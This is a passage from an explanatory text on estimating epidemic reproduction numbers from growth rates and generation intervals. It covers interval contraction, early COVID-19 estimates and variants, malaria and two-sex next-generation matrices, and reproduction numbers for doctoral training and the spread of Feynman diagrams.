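Britton and Scalia Tomba also simulated 1,000 outbreaks and estimated R from serial intervals traced backwards. The simulated tracers always identified the right infector, so these estimates do not include the error from uncertain infectors. They averaged 1.57, which is 8% too low, and none reached 1.7. Yet the same method forecast the number of cases six weeks ahead to within about 12% in most runs, because an R that was too small and intervals that were too short together still reproduced the observed growth. An accurate forecast of case numbers is therefore not evidence that the estimate of R is right.

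### Competition between infectors

Realised intervals also become shorter as an epidemic spreads, even if people are infectious for just as long. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (Kenah, Lipsitch and Robins, 2006) attributes this to competition between infectious people to infect the same susceptible person. For example, a newly infected person might take 10 days on average to infect a susceptible person in the same room. If ten newly infected people are in the room instead, and each is equally likely to transmit at any moment, the first transmission comes after 1 day on average. Only that transmission causes an infection, so only the shortest interval appears in the data.

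Kenah and colleagues proved that the mean interval contracts in this way in a broad class of epidemic models, and simulated the contraction in a population of 10,000. The intervals hardly changed at an R of 1.25 or 1.5 but contracted more at higher values, and they were shortest when the most people were infected. Champredon and Dushoff describe the same effect from the infector's side. When susceptible people are quickly becoming scarce, an infector's later contacts are less likely to cause infections than earlier ones, so a larger share of transmissions happens early.

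Early in an epidemic, competition across the whole population is negligible, but it can already be intense within a household. In simulations with small clusters of close contacts, Kenah and colleagues found that generation intervals shortened even when few people in the population were infected. They warn that most interval data come from households and hospital wards, where it is easiest to tell who infected whom. The household interval that Wallinga and Lipsitch used for the 1918 influenza may therefore have been too short for transmission across a city.

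The contraction of intervals within clusters should sometimes be left in the estimate. If everyone lives in households, some infectious contacts are with relatives who have already caught the disease, which slows the epidemic as well as shortening the intervals. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* therefore recommends correcting early intervals for growth but not for clustering. In its simulations on a contact network, using the intrinsic distribution overestimated R, because that distribution is right only for a population that mixes at random. When contacts are clustered, the right intervals to use are those that infectors actually produce, followed forward from the early phase of exponential growth.

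This makes it risky to borrow intervals from another population. Kollepara and colleagues imagine a modeller who has contact-tracing data from one population and only case counts from a second. The modeller assumes that people mix at random, when their contacts are actually fixed. In the first population the estimated recovery rate is wrong but R is right, because the intervals and the growth rate come from the same outbreak. Using that recovery rate in the second population gives a biased R. In their example the bias is worse if the modeller knows that contacts are fixed and knows the average number per person, but ignores how much that number varies.

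### When control measures change the intervals

A lockdown that halves everybody's contacts halves the infection kernel at every time since infection, so R halves and the generation-interval distribution g stays the same. Masks, and vaccines that reduce infectiousness by a constant proportion, also lower R without changing g. But isolating people who fall ill mostly prevents transmission late in an infection. The remaining transmission happens earlier on average, so the mean generation interval falls along with R.

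*Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* (Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton, 2022) illustrates this with a model of a disease resembling COVID-19. Without control measures, the mean interval is 7.38 days and R is 3.98. Adding isolation, random testing and contact tracing lowers the growth rate from 0.23 to 0.09 per day, the mean interval to 6.17 days and R to 1.67. Someone still using the old intervals would estimate R as 1.84. Someone who combined intervals from a place with strict isolation with a growth rate from a place without it would underestimate R. Both errors shrink as the growth rate approaches zero and R approaches 1.

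Quick isolation shortens serial intervals too. *Serial interval of SARS-CoV-2 was shortened over time by nonpharmaceutical interventions* reports that, in Chinese data, the serial interval averaged 3.3 days when the infector was isolated quickly and 6.8 days when isolation came late.

Isolating people when their symptoms start can also break the rule that serial and generation intervals have the same mean. Torneri, Libin and colleagues (2021), in *On realized serial and generation intervals given control measures*, simulated an outbreak in which people were isolated or quarantined as soon as they had symptoms. The mean serial interval was shorter than the mean generation interval, and serial intervals often varied less as well. They give two reasons for the shorter mean. First, people with long incubation periods have more time to infect others before isolation, so infectors tend to have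 longer incubation periods than the people they infect. Second, undiagnosed people go on infecting others until late in their illness, which produces long generation intervals that don't appear in the symptom data.

### Rival definitions of generation time

Demographers also distinguish between forward and backward measurements of generation time. Some follow women born in the same year and average their ages when they have daughters, which corresponds to T, the mean of the intrinsic distribution. Others average the ages of the mothers of this year's newborn girls, which corresponds to the mean backward interval. This second average is lower in a growing population with a settled age structure, because young mothers are relatively numerous.

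Generation time can also be defined, without using parents' ages, as the time the population takes to grow by a factor of R, which is ln R / r. In a growing population, this time falls between the forward and backward means unless all intervals are equal. The table compares the definitions for the outbreak with village-like intervals, and for hepatitis C if its intervals are exponential.

| Definition of generation time | Village-like outbreak | Hepatitis C |
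|---|---|---|
| Mean interval, following infectors forward | 5.0 days | 20 years |
| Time to grow by a factor of R | 4.8 days | 11.2 years |
| Mean interval, tracing back from new cases | 4.6 days | 6.8 years |

The definitions agree to within about three months for American women in 1920, because the population grew little in one generation, but they differ by a factor of almost three for hepatitis C.

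Anyone who puts a generation time into R = exp(rT) therefore needs to know how the source defined it. The formula gives an upper limit for R with the forward mean, as the previous section showed, and a lower limit with the backward mean. The lower limit again follows from Jensen's inequality, because R is the average of exp(rτ) over backward intervals and this curve also bends upwards. For hepatitis C with exponentially distributed intervals, the lower limit is 1.9.

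With the time to grow by a factor of R, the formula appears to be exact and to need no correction for variation. But that generation time is ln R / r, and substituting it gives

R = exp(r × ln R / r) = R

which is true of any number. The calculation is circular, because nobody can work out this generation time without already knowing R.

The definition is still useful when R comes from another source. A bacterium divides into two, so if none die, R is 2 and the generation time is the doubling time, which a microbiologist can measure from a growth curve. This calculation infers the generation time from R and r, so its result cannot then be used to infer R. If an epidemiologist took the doubling time of an epidemic as its generation time, the formula would give an R of 2 for influenza, hepatitis C and anything else that grows exponentially.

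## What the method delivered for COVID-19

Between 23 and 26 January 2020, as the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, seven research teams posted estimates of R for the new coronavirus. Most relied on similar data, reports of confirmed cases from China and particularly Wuhan, but the central estimates ranged from about 2.2 to 5.47. To stop the epidemic, health departments would have to prevent 55% of transmission if R were 2.2, and 82% if it were 5.47.

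### Seven estimates in four days

Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, looked for the source of the disagreement. The seven models looked very different, but all of them assumed that the epidemic was growing exponentially. Each estimate of R therefore came down to three numbers: the growth rate r, the mean generation interval T and the dispersion κ. Most of the teams reported R and their assumptions about intervals but not r, so Park and colleagues ran the gamma formula backwards:

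r = (R^κ − 1)/(κT)

The table lists the teams by first author. The last column shows the formula's result for each team's central values, or for the middle of the range if the team gave only a range. Imai's team did not report κ, so Park and colleagues assumed 0.5. Park and colleagues also supplied the growth rate for Majumder and Mandl.

| Team | R | T (days) | κ | Implied r (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
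| Riou and Althaus | 2.2 (1.4–3.8) | 7–14 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Majumder and Mandl | 2.0–3.1 | 6–10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Liu | 2.92 (2.28–3.67) | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Imai | 2.6 (1.5–3.5) | 8.4 | not reported | 0.15 |
| Bedford | 1.5–3.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Read | 3.8 (3.6–4.0) | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Zhao | 5.47 (4.16–7.10) | 7.6–8.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Read's and Zhao's teams found nearly the same growth rate. Their estimates of R differ mainly because Zhao's team assumed that generation intervals vary less. With a κ of 0.5, Zhao's estimate would fall from 5.47 to about 4.1.

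The larger disagreement is over the growth rate, r. The implied doubling times range from under 3 days to more than 7, although r is supposed to be the easy quantity to measure. An accurate estimate of r requires the share of infections that are recorded to stay constant, and that share was probably changing fast in January 2020. China released official diagnostic guidelines on 17 January. When Zhao's team assumed that the reporting rate had doubled between then and 20 January, their estimate of R dropped from 5.47 to 3.30.

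Park and colleagues pooled the teams' estimates of r, T and κ instead of averaging the seven values of R. They turned each team's published range into a probability distribution, drew 100,000 sets of values from it, and calculated r for each set. They then treated the teams' values of r as a sample from one common distribution and estimated its mean, and did the same for T and κ. The pooled values are below, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right). The last column shows how R changes as one component moves across its interval while the other two stay at their central values.

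| Component | Pooled value | 95% credible interval | Resulting range of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, r | 0.17 per day | 0.12–0.25 | 2.3–4.3 |
| Mean interval, T | 8.51 days | 7.60–9.63 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Dispersion, κ | 0.50 | 0.26–1.10 | 2.4–3.4 |

The pooled R was 3.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.6. Most of the uncertainty came from the growth rate, r, some from the dispersion and very little from the mean interval. That order would change as more data made the estimate of r more precise. When Park and colleagues repeated the calculation with r known four times as precisely, the assumptions about intervals mattered more. Modellers who ignore uncertainty about intervals therefore become more overconfident as an epidemic goes on.

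The seven teams were too confident. None of them allowed for uncertainty in κ, and six of the seven gave a narrower range for R than the pooled range. Read's team had put R between 3.6 and 4.0, but revised its estimate to 3.11 on 28 January. Even the pooled range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the seven studies as independent when they shared much of their data.

Splitting R into a growth rate and a generation interval also helps with later comparisons. A study of 11 European countries implies much faster growth than the pooled rate for China, although its R of about 3.8 looks consistent with the Chinese estimates. The study assumed a mean interval of 6.5 days, which with that R implies a growth rate of about 0.27 per day.

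### A higher growth rate for Wuhan

Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, estimated the growth rate of Wuhan's epidemic without using the city's case counts. If infections in the city were growing quickly, infected travellers would reach other provinces in quick succession. Sanche and colleagues combined the dates of the first known arrivals in 26 provinces with travel data from mobile phones, and obtained a growth rate of 0.29 per day. A second model, fitted to the number of travellers diagnosed outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan, gave 0.30. Reported deaths in Hubei grew by 0.22 to 0.27 per day. After testing how gaps in surveillance might affect the result, the team settled on a range of 0.21 to 0.30, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days.

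They converted that growth rate to R by assuming a mean serial interval of 6 to 9 days, and got a median R of 5.7, with a 95% range from 3.8 to 8.9. Most of the difference from the pooled estimate of 3.0 comes from the growth rate, since a rate of 0.29 with the pooled T and κ gives an R of about 5.

The estimate also depends on the assumed generation interval. Sanche and colleagues considered a mean below 6 days unlikely because hospitals in Wuhan were not isolating patients quickly at first. Several later studies put the mean between 3 and 6 days. With a mean of 5 days and a κ of 0.2, a growth rate of 0.29 gives an R of only 3.6. But *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* notes that those studies relied on serial intervals, which introduce biases, and that another analysis found considerably longer generation intervals for the original strain. The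 high estimate may therefore have used the wrong r, the wrong T, both or neither.

More data did not make the published estimates agree. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* (Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies from the first ten months of the pandemic, which used many different methods. In the 81 studies in its meta-analysis, R ranged from 0.4 to 12.58, with a pooled value of 2.66. Studies with more than two months of data also disagreed. Some of this variation must be real, since people in different countries have different numbers of contacts. But 6% of the estimates were below 1, which is inconsistent with an epidemic that was spreading rapidly.

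Dhungel and colleagues conclude that governments should not base policy on R, partly because they could pick whichever estimate suited them. In March 2020 England's chief medical officer gave 60% as the threshold for herd immunity, the share of people who must be immune for an epidemic to stop growing. This corresponds to an R of 2.5, and only 31% of the estimates published by then were that low. Dhungel and colleagues recommend relying on hospital use, deaths, doubling times and test results instead. This avoids assumptions about intervals, but a government cannot work out how many people to vaccinate from a doubling time alone.

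### More infections, or earlier ones?

The problem came up again with new variants. When a variant spreads faster than the strain it is replacing, each infected person may be infecting more people, or infecting them sooner.

The difference in growth rates is comparatively easy to measure. If a variant's growth rate is 0.1 per day higher than the old strain's, the ratio of new variant cases to old-strain cases doubles about every week. Laboratories can follow this ratio in a sample of positive tests, and changes in the amount of testing have little effect on it if they affect both strains equally. Early observations of Alpha, the variant that spread through England in late 2020, suggested a growth rate about 0.1 per day higher than the old strain's.

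A modeller needs the generation intervals of both strains to convert that advantage of 0.1 per day into a ratio of reproduction numbers. Suppose that cases of the old strain are level, so its R is 1, and that its intervals have a mean of 5 days and a κ of 0.2. The variant's R is then 1.61 if it has the same intervals, 1.38 if its mean interval is two thirds as long, and 2.01 if its mean interval is one and a half times as long. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* repeated this calculation for growing, level and shrinking epidemics, and for a range of dispersions. The same advantage was compatible with ratios from 1.1 to 2.3.

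A single growth advantage therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but growth advantages measured under different conditions can. For example, suppose an old strain has an R of 1.5 and generation intervals of exactly 6 days. One variant infects 50% more people than the old strain, with the same generation intervals. Another infects as many people as the old strain, but in half the time. A lockdown then halves the transmission of all three.

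| | Old strain | Variant that infects more people | Variant that infects people sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation interval | 6 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| R before lockdown | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Growth rate before lockdown | 0.068 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| R during lockdown | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate during lockdown | −0.048 | 0.020 | −0.096 |

Before the lockdown, the two variants grow at the same rate. During the lockdown, the first keeps spreading, while the second dies out faster than the old strain because its shorter generations speed up decline as well as growth.

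*Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* turns this into an estimation method. It plots the variant's growth rate against the old strain's in many weeks. A variant with a higher R but the same generation intervals gives a line above the line of equal growth rates, with a slope slightly greater than 1. Shorter intervals make the line steeper, and longer ones make it flatter. In simulations, the method nearly always recovered the difference in R, but it recovered the difference in mean intervals only when transmission had changed a great deal and the samples were large.

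England's data on Alpha met both conditions. A common test failed to detect one of Alpha's genes, so laboratories could count the variant without sequencing it. Alpha rose from almost nothing to nearly all cases in about 25 weeks, while restrictions tightened and loosened. Its estimated R was 54% higher than for earlier strains, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 63%. The estimated mean generation interval was 6% longer, but the data were compatible with anything from 10% shorter to 21% longer.

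Delta replaced Alpha in spring 2021. England's data gave only a rough estimate of Delta's advantage in R, from 7% to 451%, because conditions there changed so little during those weeks. The researchers then compared 11 European countries when Delta passed half of all cases in each. Transmission differed between the countries, so they could use those differences as they had earlier used changes over time. They estimated that Delta's R was 140% higher than Alpha's (interval 98% to 182%), and again found no clear change in the mean generation interval.

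The comparison assumes that Delta had the same advantage in every country. That may not hold, because Delta may have partly escaped immunity and some countries had vaccinated more people than others. The result also depends on the assumption that Delta's mean interval was 6.5 days. If the interval were one day shorter, Delta's advantage in R would fall from 140% to 106%, and if it were two days shorter, to 77%.

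Contact tracers would have trouble detecting a one-day difference between two variants' mean generation intervals. Pung, Russell and Kucharski (2024) simulated such a difference in *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*. Even with exact infection times for 100 infector–infectee pairs, a study had a 32% chance of detecting it if nobody isolated. The chance rose to 66% if people isolated an average of four days after their symptoms began, because isolation made the intervals less variable. With serial intervals, the chances were 29% and 54%.

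A much larger Italian study offers some independent support for similar intervals. *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* uses 9,724 cases in 3,545 households and estimates a mean generation interval of 7.1 days for Alpha and 6.5 for Delta, with widely overlapping credible intervals. The mean serial intervals in those households were only 2.4 days for Alpha and 2.7 for Delta, so using them in place of the generation intervals would have made Delta look like the slower variant.

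Timing may have mattered more for Omicron, which followed Delta. *Shorter serial intervals in SARS-CoV-2 cases with Omicron BA.1 variant* reports that Dutch serial intervals were 0.2 to 0.6 days shorter for Omicron than for Delta, and suggests that this partly explains Omicron's rapid growth. Incubation periods were also shorter, which supports a biological explanation. However, Dutch isolation and quarantine rules were stricter for Omicron during most of the study, and quick isolation also shortens serial intervals.

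### When the growth rate is the better guide

Whether these uncertainties matter for control depends on the type of intervention. A constant-strength intervention, such as an idealised lockdown, divides the infection kernel by the same number at every time since infection. A constant-speed intervention finds and isolates infected people at a constant rate φ, so someone infected τ days ago has probability exp(−φτ) of not yet being isolated.

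To prove the rule that such isolation stops an epidemic if φ is at least r, Dushoff and Park use the density of backward intervals, R g(τ) exp(−rτ). The infection kernel R g(τ) is this backward density multiplied by exp(rτ). Isolation multiplies the kernel by exp(−φτ), which leaves

backward density × exp((r − φ)τ)

If φ equals r, the exponential factor is 1 and only the backward density remains. The area under that density is 1, so the new R is 1. For any other φ, the epidemic's new growth rate is r − φ, whatever the generation intervals are.

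Suppose a variant grows by 0.1 per day while the old strain stays level, and a government assumes that both have a mean generation interval of 5 days. Under that assumption, it can bring the variant's R down to 0.9 by cutting all contacts by 44% or by isolating infected people at a rate of 0.123 per day. The table shows what happens if the assumption is wrong.

| Variant's true mean interval | R before | R after cutting contacts | Growth rate with isolation |
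|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 days | 1.38 | 0.77 | −0.023 per day |
| 5 days | 1.61 | 0.90 | −0.023 per day |
| 7.5 days | 2.01 | 1.12 | −0.023 per day |

If the variant's generation intervals are longer than assumed, cutting contacts fails to stop it. Isolation works equally well in all three cases because it subtracts from the growth rate, which the government measured directly.

Real isolation programmes do not isolate people at a constant rate, so their effect depends on when transmission happens. Dushoff and Park consider how much COVID-19 transmission happens before symptoms, in an epidemic that doubles every 3 days. As with early transmission of HIV, a larger share means a smaller R for the same growth, so a lockdown needs to prevent less transmission. Isolating people once they have symptoms works less well, because more of the infections have already happened. Contact tracing that finds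 people soon after infection works better, because it isolates people at the highest rate early on, when more of the transmission happens.

Modellers can get such questions wrong by holding R fixed while they vary the intervals. Shorter intervals then make the simulated epidemic grow faster than the real one, so early transmission looks more dangerous than it is. For a newly arrived disease, Dushoff and Park recommend fixing the growth rate r instead, because data constrain it best. Yet only one of the seven teams from January 2020 reported a doubling time.

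R is the natural scale for vaccination against an established disease, where planners need to know what share of people must be immune. The choice between R and the growth rate matters less for short-term warning. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* finds that both measures signalled most of Spain's waves of hospital admissions and deaths several weeks before case numbers did. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, which discusses models behind the British government's official figures, describes growth rates as easier to estimate but argues that no single measure is enough to guide policy.

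### Current practice

Epidemiologists still make the same calculation, usually with generation intervals from earlier studies. According to *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), standard practice is still to treat the generation interval as constant over time. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) estimates growth rates, doubling times and reproduction numbers together. It assumes gamma-distributed intervals with a mean of 3.3 days for COVID-19 and 7.5 days for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

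Estimates from small epidemics are much more uncertain. *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* covers a viral disease of cattle in Sardinia, where weekly new outbreaks rose from 4 to 14 during the four weeks of exponential growth. The estimated growth rate was 0.366 per week, with a confidence interval of 0.053 to 0.684. With an assumed generation interval of two weeks, R was 1.73, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to about 2.5. Assuming 1.5 or 4 weeks instead changed the central estimate to 1.55 or 2.50. The estimate of 1.73 equals 1 + rT, the formula for exponentially distributed generation intervals, where r is the growth rate and T is the mean interval. If every interval lasted exactly two weeks, R would be 2.08.

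*Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics Using Wastewater Data and Population-Weighted Distance* (Palacio, Ensor and colleagues, 2026) estimated R for RSV in Houston from virus levels at 15 wastewater sources. The generation interval, with a mean of 7.5 days, came from a 2014 review of serial intervals. Palacio and colleagues ran the model twice, once treating each area as a separate epidemic and once allowing people to infect others in neighbouring areas. In their preferred version, the two sets of infection estimates were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997 on a logarithmic scale, but the estimates of R agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.91. The virus measurements constrain the number of infections much more closely than they constrain R, and there was no true value of R to check the estimates against. Palacio and colleagues recommend that health departments use estimated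 infections as their main measure and report R with suitably wide intervals.

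## What has to count as one offspring and one generation

The COVID-19 estimates all counted people infected by other people. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, which pick it up by biting an infected person and later pass it on by biting someone else. Anyone who calculates R for malaria therefore has to decide whether an infected mosquito counts as an offspring or only as a stage on the way to the next infected person.

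### Two reproduction numbers for malaria

Suppose an infected person infects *a* mosquitoes on average, and an infected mosquito infects *b* people. The number of newly infected people then multiplies by *ab* over each full cycle from people to mosquitoes and back. If the cycle counts as one generation, *R* is *ab*. If each of its two steps counts as a generation, *R* is √(*ab*), since multiplying by √(*ab*) twice gives *ab*.

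With a = 2 and b = 4.5, R is 9 per cycle and 3 per step. An outbreak that starts with 100 infected people would go like this:

| Step | New infections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 people |
| 1 | 200 mosquitoes |
| 2 | 900 people |
| 3 | 1,800 mosquitoes |
| 4 | 8,100 people |

These steps multiply the infections by 2 and 4.5 in turn, and 3 is only the geometric mean. Li, Blakeley and Smith? (2011), in *The Failure of R0*, doubt that such a mean has any biological meaning. (The question mark is part of the third author's surname.) They also consider a disease that passes from people to ticks, from ticks to livestock, and back to people who eat the meat. If the average numbers of infections at the three steps are 2, 4 and 3, one infected person leads to 24 more infected people, but R per step is only 2.88, the cube root of 24.

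A number and its square root lie on the same side of 1, so either version of R correctly predicts whether malaria will spread. But the rule for control, 1 − 1/R, gives 89% for an R of 9 and 67% for an R of 3. Each is right for a different measure. A vaccine that stops people from catching malaria acts on one step of the cycle, so it has to prevent 89% of human infections. A repellent acts on both steps, because a bite can infect either the person or the mosquito. Preventing 67% of bites cuts each step to a third and the whole cycle to a ninth.

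The generation interval has to cover the same part of the life cycle as R. Suppose that each step takes exactly 15 days.

| One generation | R | Generation interval | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 9 | 30 days | 0.073 per day |
| One step | 3 | 15 days | 0.073 per day |

Both rows describe the same epidemic, and either is fine as long as nobody mixes values from the two. An epidemiologist who measures the growth rate r and uses T = 15 days in R = exp(rT) will get R = 3. If a health department takes this to be the number of people each infected person infects, it will vaccinate too few people.

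### Counting several types of offspring at once

When infections come in several types, epidemiologists put the average numbers of offspring into a next-generation matrix. Each column stands for a type of infector, and each row for a type of new infection. For malaria, the matrix is:

| | Caused by one infected person | Caused by one infected mosquito |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 0 | b |
| Mosquitoes infected | a | 0 |

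R is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix multiplies some mix of types without changing its proportions. With a = 2 and b = 4.5, for example, a generation of 300 people and 200 mosquitoes produces one of 900 people and 600 mosquitoes. Both numbers triple, so 3 is an eigenvalue. The matrix gives √(ab) rather than ab because every infected mosquito counts as an offspring.

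The entries are rates multiplied by durations, as *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains for models of this kind. *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate* (Coste, Sait and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a virus that spreads mostly between the sexes. An infected woman infects 0.1 women and 0.9 men per week and recovers after 2 weeks on average. An infected man infects 0.45 women and 0.05 men per week and recovers after about 1.1 weeks.

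| | Caused by one infected woman | Caused by one infected man |
|---|---|---|
| Women infected | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Men infected | 1.8 | 0.056 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.556 |

Write k₁₂ for the entry in row 1 and column 2, and so on. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix are the solutions of

x² − (k₁₁ + k₂₂)x + (k₁₁k₂₂ − k₁₂k₂₁) = 0

Here the equation is x² − 0.256x − 0.889 = 0, and its larger solution is 1.079. As a check, a generation of 3,625 women and 6,375 men infects about 3,912 women and 6,879 men, so both groups grow by 7.9%. R is an average of 2.0 and 0.556, weighted by each sex's share of a generation once those shares stop changing.

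The growth rate alone cannot determine the four unknown entries of such a matrix. Green, Ferguson and Cori (2022), in *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics*, assume the relative sizes of the entries and use r only to find their overall size. They multiply each entry by the average of exp(−rτ) over the infector's generation intervals, then choose the R that makes the largest eigenvalue equal to 1. This condition is the Euler–Lotka equation for several types. For malaria, it gives the same ab as the ordinary equation with person-to-person intervals. In their calculations, using one group's intervals for everyone caused a large error in R if, for instance, people without symptoms infected others on a different schedule.

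### Dividing the same life cycle in different ways

Cushing and Diekmann (2016) point out in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)* that to calculate R from its definition, a modeller must specify which events count as reproduction and which only move an existing individual into another state.

A model of plant disease that Li and colleagues discuss allows two reasonable answers. Infected plants infect their neighbours, and some of their seeds carry the infection too. Suppose that an infected plant infects 0.8 neighbours on average during its life, and that the seedling which replaces it has a 50% chance of being infected. If an infected seedling counts as a new individual, each infected plant has 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 offspring. If the seedling counts as a continuation of its parent, an infection lasts for two plant lifetimes on average, and R is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. More generally, if a plant infects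 c neighbours and a fraction q of the seedlings are infected, the two values of R are

c + q and c/(1 − q)

Both are above 1 exactly when c is greater than 1 − q. The researchers who built the model could not determine which value was right.

The threshold is the same because an infection that exactly replaces itself has an R of 1 and a growth rate of zero, however the modeller divides its life. Away from 1, the values can differ a great deal. Li and colleagues demonstrate this by adding the same arbitrary number to an infection's gains and losses. If each case produces 2 new cases a year and ends at a rate of 1 per year, R is 2/1 = 2. Adding 5 to both rates gives 7/6, or about 1.17, although the growth rate is still 1 per year. They also derive five different formulas with a threshold at 1 from a single malaria model. Some of these are deliberately artificial and can't be defended biologically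 as counts of offspring. The plant example is harder to dismiss because both of its values count something real.

Sometimes a health department can act on only one group. For this purpose Roberts and Heesterbeek, two mathematical epidemiologists, introduced the type reproduction number, which counts only infections in that group and follows every chain through the other groups until it comes back. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the formula for two groups:

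T₁ = k₁₁ + k₁₂k₂₁/(1 − k₂₂)

T₁ here is a number of people, not a time. In the two-sex example, a woman infects 0.2 women directly. She also infects 1.8 men, who infect a few more men, which makes 1.8/(1 − 0.056), or about 1.91 men in total. Each of these men infects 0.5 women, which brings T₁ to 1.15. The same calculation for men gives 1.18. So a vaccine would have to protect 7% of everybody, or 13% of women if only women are vaccinated, or 15% of men if only men are. The formula works only if k₂₂ is below 1. If it is above 1, the second group can sustain the epidemic alone, and no measure limited to the first group will end it. For malaria, the type reproduction number is ab for both people and mosquitoes.

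The unit can also be larger than a person. *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* (Fraser, 2007) shows how to estimate the number of households each infected household infects.

After fixing the unit and the events, a modeller still has to choose whom to average over. The eigenvalue describes an average member of a generation. Coste and colleagues propose averaging over a cohort instead, meaning everyone infected at the same time. In their two-sex example, women mostly catch the virus from men, who infect others sooner after their own infection than women do. Because the epidemic is growing, this makes women slightly more common among a day's new cases (36.7%) than in a generation (36.25%). Women infect more people than men do, so R is 1.085 for a cohort and 1.079 for a generation. The single-type Euler–Lotka equation of the earlier sections also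 gives 1.085, because its infection kernel averages over a cohort. The two values are equal if all new cases start in the same state, as in the SIR model, or if a new case's type does not depend on who caused it.

A difference of 0.006 hardly matters, but the cohort value is much easier to measure. Coste and colleagues used the same matrix to simulate a 50-year study of an animal population in which researchers tagged all 29,683 newborns. The cohort estimate could use 17,864 of them, but the generation estimate could use only 10,451, because births in later generations were spread over so many years that few generations were complete when the study ended. The generation estimate also required knowing every animal's mother.

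### Why this seldom causes trouble in epidemics

For a disease like influenza, these choices rarely mislead anyone. An infection is a distinct event that a laboratory can detect, it normally has one infector, and epidemiologists all measure a generation from one human infection to the next. Two teams may disagree about the data, as those in January 2020 did, but they are trying to count the same thing.

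For diseases with more than one host, the reproduction number depends more heavily on the convention used. According to *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics*, researchers usually report the value for the whole transmission cycle. *Two-Host, Two-Vector Basic Reproduction Ratio (R0) for Bluetongue*, on a livestock disease that midges spread, also favours the cycle value, which is what researchers measure in the field. *Neural parameter calibration for dengue outbreak forecasting* (2026) instead uses the square root, which gives the value per transmission step. The two conventions differ greatly at high values. In *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria*, Smith, McKenzie and colleagues (2007) estimated R for 121 African populations, with results from around 1 to more than 3,000. A cycle value of 3,000 would be about 55 per step.

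The generation interval also needs a convention. For two mosquito-borne viruses, *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* measures it from one host's infection to the next host's, by adding up the durations of four stages of the cycle. The matching R is the number of hosts infected per host.

AI research has no such convention yet, but researchers have calculated reproduction numbers for two parts of academic life where they could at least count the offspring.

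### Professors and their doctoral students

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) treats professors as a population that reproduces by training doctoral students. An engineering professor in the United States produces an average of 7.8 PhD graduates over a career. If the number of posts is constant, only one of those graduates can take over the professor's job, so only 1/7.8, or 12.8%, of graduates can obtain an academic post in the country.

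*Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* follows the same measure from 2006 to 2021. The measure rose by about 0.31 a year at first but did not change significantly after 2015. Averages by discipline ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering.

The R of 7.8 counts graduates per professor, so it does not measure growth in the number of professors. Graduates are an intermediate stage, like mosquitoes in malaria. If every graduate became a professor and a generation lasted 30 years, the number of professors would double about every ten years. But only 12.8% of graduates become professors, so the full cycle from professor to professor has an R of 1. This follows from Larson and colleagues' assumption that the number of posts is constant.

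The figure of 7.8 does measure competition for jobs, but it may exaggerate it. According to an article in Discover, many graduates have no wish to become professors, so the number could be well above 1 without any surplus of candidates. If half of graduates left academia by choice, for example, there would be 3.9 candidates for each post. Larson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not estimate how many leave.

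### The spread of Feynman diagrams

*The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) estimated R for the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that help physicists organise long calculations about interacting particles. Physicists began using them in the United States in 1949, and an adopter could teach others to use them, much as an infected person infects others.

The team counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams in each country's main physics journal, from 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. They went through the journals page by page instead of searching for citations, because early authors often cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and later ones used the diagrams without citing the papers.

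They then fitted three epidemic models to the counts. In the SIR model, people adopt the idea at once and may later drop it. The SEI model adds a period of learning before adoption and assumes that adopters never drop the idea. The SEIZ model also includes sceptics, who compete with adopters for newcomers. The table shows the average R over many fitted parameter sets.

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
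|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 6.8 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| SEI | 23.2 | 105.4 | 55.9 |
| SEIZ | 15.0 | 65.2 | 25.1 |

Japan has the highest R in every model. This agrees with the historical record, since Japanese particle theorists had just founded a national group whose informal newsletter spread the new methods. The values of R are much less certain. For the Soviet Union, the average R ranges from 6 to 56 across models that fit the data almost equally well. The best SEI and SEIZ fits missed by an average of 1.44 authors per data point, and the SIR fit missed by 1.49.

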